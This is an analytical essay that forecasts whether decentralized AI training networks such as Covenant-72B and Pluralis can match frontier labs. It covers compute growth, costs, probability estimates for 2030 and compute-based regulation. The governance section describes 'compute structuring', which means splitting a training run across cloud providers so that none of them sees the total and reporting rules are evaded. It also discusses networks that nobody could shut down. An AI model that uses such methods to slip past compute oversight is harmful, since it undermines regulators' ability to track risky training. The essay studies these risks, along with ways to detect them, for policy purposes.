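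Money is also a limit. If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, a network whose compute grows 20-fold a year has to spend 20 / 1.49 = 13 times more each year. The chips for Covenant-72B cost an estimated $2.4 million to rent. A run on the same trend would cost over $400 million after two years and nearly $6 billion after three. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Bitcoin pays its miners about $13 billion a year, so a token could in principle raise enough, but no AI network's token has come close to that amount.

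### Did the trend continue in 2026?

Covenant-72B, which was still training when Epoch AI published its projection, finished in March 2026 with about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the trend starts from Consilience's 2.9 × 10^23 at the end of 2025, it reaches 5 × 10^23 by March, so Covenant-72B was on schedule. If it starts from 6 × 10^23, the top of Epoch AI's range, Covenant-72B used less than half the projected compute.

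No distributed run with published figures has used more compute than Covenant-72B since. To keep up with the trend, a run in early December would have needed between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, 10 to 20 times what Covenant-72B used. Avraham and colleagues describe how 330 contributors trained Pluralis-8B with 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a hundredth of the trend level in July. In August, greyAll's model card still described Teutonic's 110-billion-parameter successor as untrained.

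This is partly unfair to Pluralis and Macrocosmos, which were testing how to use cheaper machines, not trying to set a compute record. A single large run could also restore the trend in 2027. Still, the largest run hardly grew in 2026, the first full year after the projection.

Meanwhile, Epoch AI still estimates that the labs' training compute is growing 5-fold a year. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, five times the figure in Epoch AI's article of the previous December. Running at 30% of its theoretical speed for 100 days, it could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the Bitcoin limit. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028.

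Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute the newest models used. Informal estimates for the strongest models of 2026 start at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the text-training stage. Extending the trend of 5-fold annual growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10^27 by now. The gap with Covenant-72B is therefore between 2,700-fold and 10,000-fold, rather than 1,000-fold. If the networks returned to 20-fold annual growth now and hit no limit, they would take 5.7 to 6.7 years to catch up, until 2032 or 2033. One year without growth has pushed that date back by about two years.

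### Odds from past cases

Brukhman would reply that people always underestimate decentralized networks, and the past cases are the right evidence for testing that claim. All six failed, but that doesn't prove success is impossible, so a plain success rate of 0% is misleading. Laplace's eighteenth-century correction assumes that every success rate is equally likely at first, and puts the chance that the next case succeeds at (wins + 1) / (cases + 2). With no cases, that gives 1/2.

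In the table, a win means displacement.

| Cases counted | Wins | Cases | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six forecasts about music, servers, supercomputers, storage and telephones | 0 | 6 | 13% |
| Those six plus the internet, Wikipedia, Linux and Bitcoin | 3 | 10 | 33% |
| Only the eight in which people pooled equipment | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| Only volunteer computing and Bitcoin, which pooled processors | 0 | 2 | 25% |
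| Brukhman's precedents: the personal computer, the internet and open-source software | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| The ten forecasts plus 20 abandoned free projects (an invented number) | 3 | 30 | 13% |

The estimated chance that distributed training will match the frontier labs ranges from 13% to 80%, depending mostly on who chose the historical cases. Two failures give a higher chance than six because Laplace's rule of succession starts at 50% and moves away from that only gradually as cases are added. The rule also assumes that cases are independent random draws, but these cases are neither independent nor randomly chosen.

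The most defensible starting estimate is about 20%, because internet-wide training pools equipment, as those eight networks did. The estimate is not tied to a date, and displacement can take decades. Linux took 26 years to reach all 500 of the fastest supercomputers, and AOL's dial-up service outlasted the forecast of its extinction by three decades. Displacing the labs is harder than training one model as good as their best, so 20% may be too low for that narrower goal.

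Research on older technology forecasts gives optimists some support. In 2002 Richard Albright reported a panel's judgments of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century. Fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right. However, those forecasts were mostly about what machines would be able to do, and forecasters of decentralization have tended to get that part right too, as Negroponte did with the spread of Wi-Fi.

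### Four estimates for 2030

"Matching the frontier" can mean several things, and the odds differ greatly between them. These estimates are judgements based partly on the arithmetic above.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A network trains a model from scratch that is as good as the frontier labs' best at the time | about 1% |
| A network trains a model from scratch that is as good as the labs' best of 2026 | about 25% |
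| The same, but the network may start from a model that someone else trained | about 85% |
| A frontier lab trains a leading model across its own sites with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo | about 70% |

A 20% chance of matching the frontier is odds of 1 to 4. The labs' lead at every plausible ceiling, the cost of 20-fold growth and the flat year are all much more likely if networks never catch up. If this evidence is five times as likely in that case, the odds fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. The factor of five is a guess, and a factor of two would give 11%. Both figures are for catching up eventually. The estimate for catching up by 2030 is 1%, because that would require either growth well above 20-fold a year, starting now, or a long halt at the frontier labs. Most of the 1% comes from the chance of a halt.

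Matching the frontier labs four years late is much easier, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less compute. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, roughly its historical pace, then matching in 2030 a 2026 model that used 1.3 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP would take 81 times less compute, or 1.6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 33 to 130 times Covenant-72B's compute. At Covenant-72B's cost per FLOP, adjusted for better chips, the run would cost $16 million to $63 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

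The estimate is still only 25%. The labs' best models also depend on data, reinforcement learning and staff that a small organisation would struggle to match, and nobody has shown that hundreds of participants can train one model without a serious loss of quality. A network might also have little reason to try. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weights model on its cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the closed models. Anyone who wants a free model would choose GLM-5.3 over a network's model that was four years behind.

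Those free models are also why the third estimate is so high. A network can download a recent one and improve it with reinforcement learning, as Prime Intellect did in 2025. Such a network would trail the frontier labs by months, but the company that trained the original model would deserve most of the credit. The main risks to this estimate are that companies stop publishing strong models or that the people running networks lose interest in improving them.

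The most likely change to the industry is that large companies will adopt distributed training methods themselves. OpenAI and Google have both already trained leading models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to quickly adopt any decentralized method that beats their own. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre.

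Companies with that much fibre have less need for low-communication methods in ordinary training, so these methods are more promising for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a very large run to go to generating synthetic data and attempts at problems, work that is easier to divide among sites. The 70% estimate allows for the possibility that these companies will use such methods without announcing it.

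### Rules that count compute

A network four years behind would be no commercial threat to the frontier labs, but it could be a problem for governments, because a model can be dangerous even when better ones exist. If the strongest models of 2026 can help someone carry out a serious attack, a 2030 model of the same ability can too, unless defences have improved by then.

Several governments base their AI rules on training compute because it is easier to measure than a model's abilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer takes on extra duties. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus among the models above that threshold, at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of the threshold, a gap that 20-fold annual growth would close in about a year.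 A run at Folding@home's ceiling would use twice the threshold.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If regulators raised the threshold to keep the list short, they would exempt the networks' models for longer, even as those models became more capable. Otherwise, they would eventually have to decide who is responsible for a model that hundreds of strangers trained.

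Enforcement relies on large data centres being hard to hide. They need land, building permits and a lot of electricity, and few companies own them. Low-communication methods weaken enforcement because a network's machines may be too small and scattered to notice, and because a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a run this way "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Cloud companies could detect it more easily if they shared information with one another.

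Researchers disagree about how serious a problem distributed training poses for compute governance. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. The paper also discusses Mueller's more sceptical argument that governments could regulate AI compute as a general capability only by controlling all distributed computing.

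In Transformer's article, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about distributed training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, so governments could track their chip purchases and ask cloud companies about their largest customers. Reinforcement learning might change this, according to the article, because it needs less communication between machines.

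Heim and Pilz make the stronger case about frontier runs. Nobody can hide 1.5 million chips by distributing them, and the ceilings suggest that a pool of independent owners will not reach that size. Their argument is weaker for models that trail the frontier. At Covenant-72B's price per FLOP, reaching the EU rule's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $50 million today. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, it will cost about $10 million in 2030, which many organisations besides the dozen large companies could afford.

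Distributed training would cause only part of that problem, since companies already publish strong models that governments cannot recall. Kryś and colleagues therefore suggest judging the networks by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists. If the networks lag far behind and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene. If companies stopped publishing their models, the networks would matter more, because they might become the main source of new open weights.

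Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody could switch off a fully decentralized network. No network has reached that stage. Pluralis still controls which machines can join its runs, so a court order against the company would probably stop one. Bittensor might be harder to stop. BlockEden.xyz reported that after Covenant AI left in April 2026, other participants restarted all three of its projects from the published code, without a central operator.
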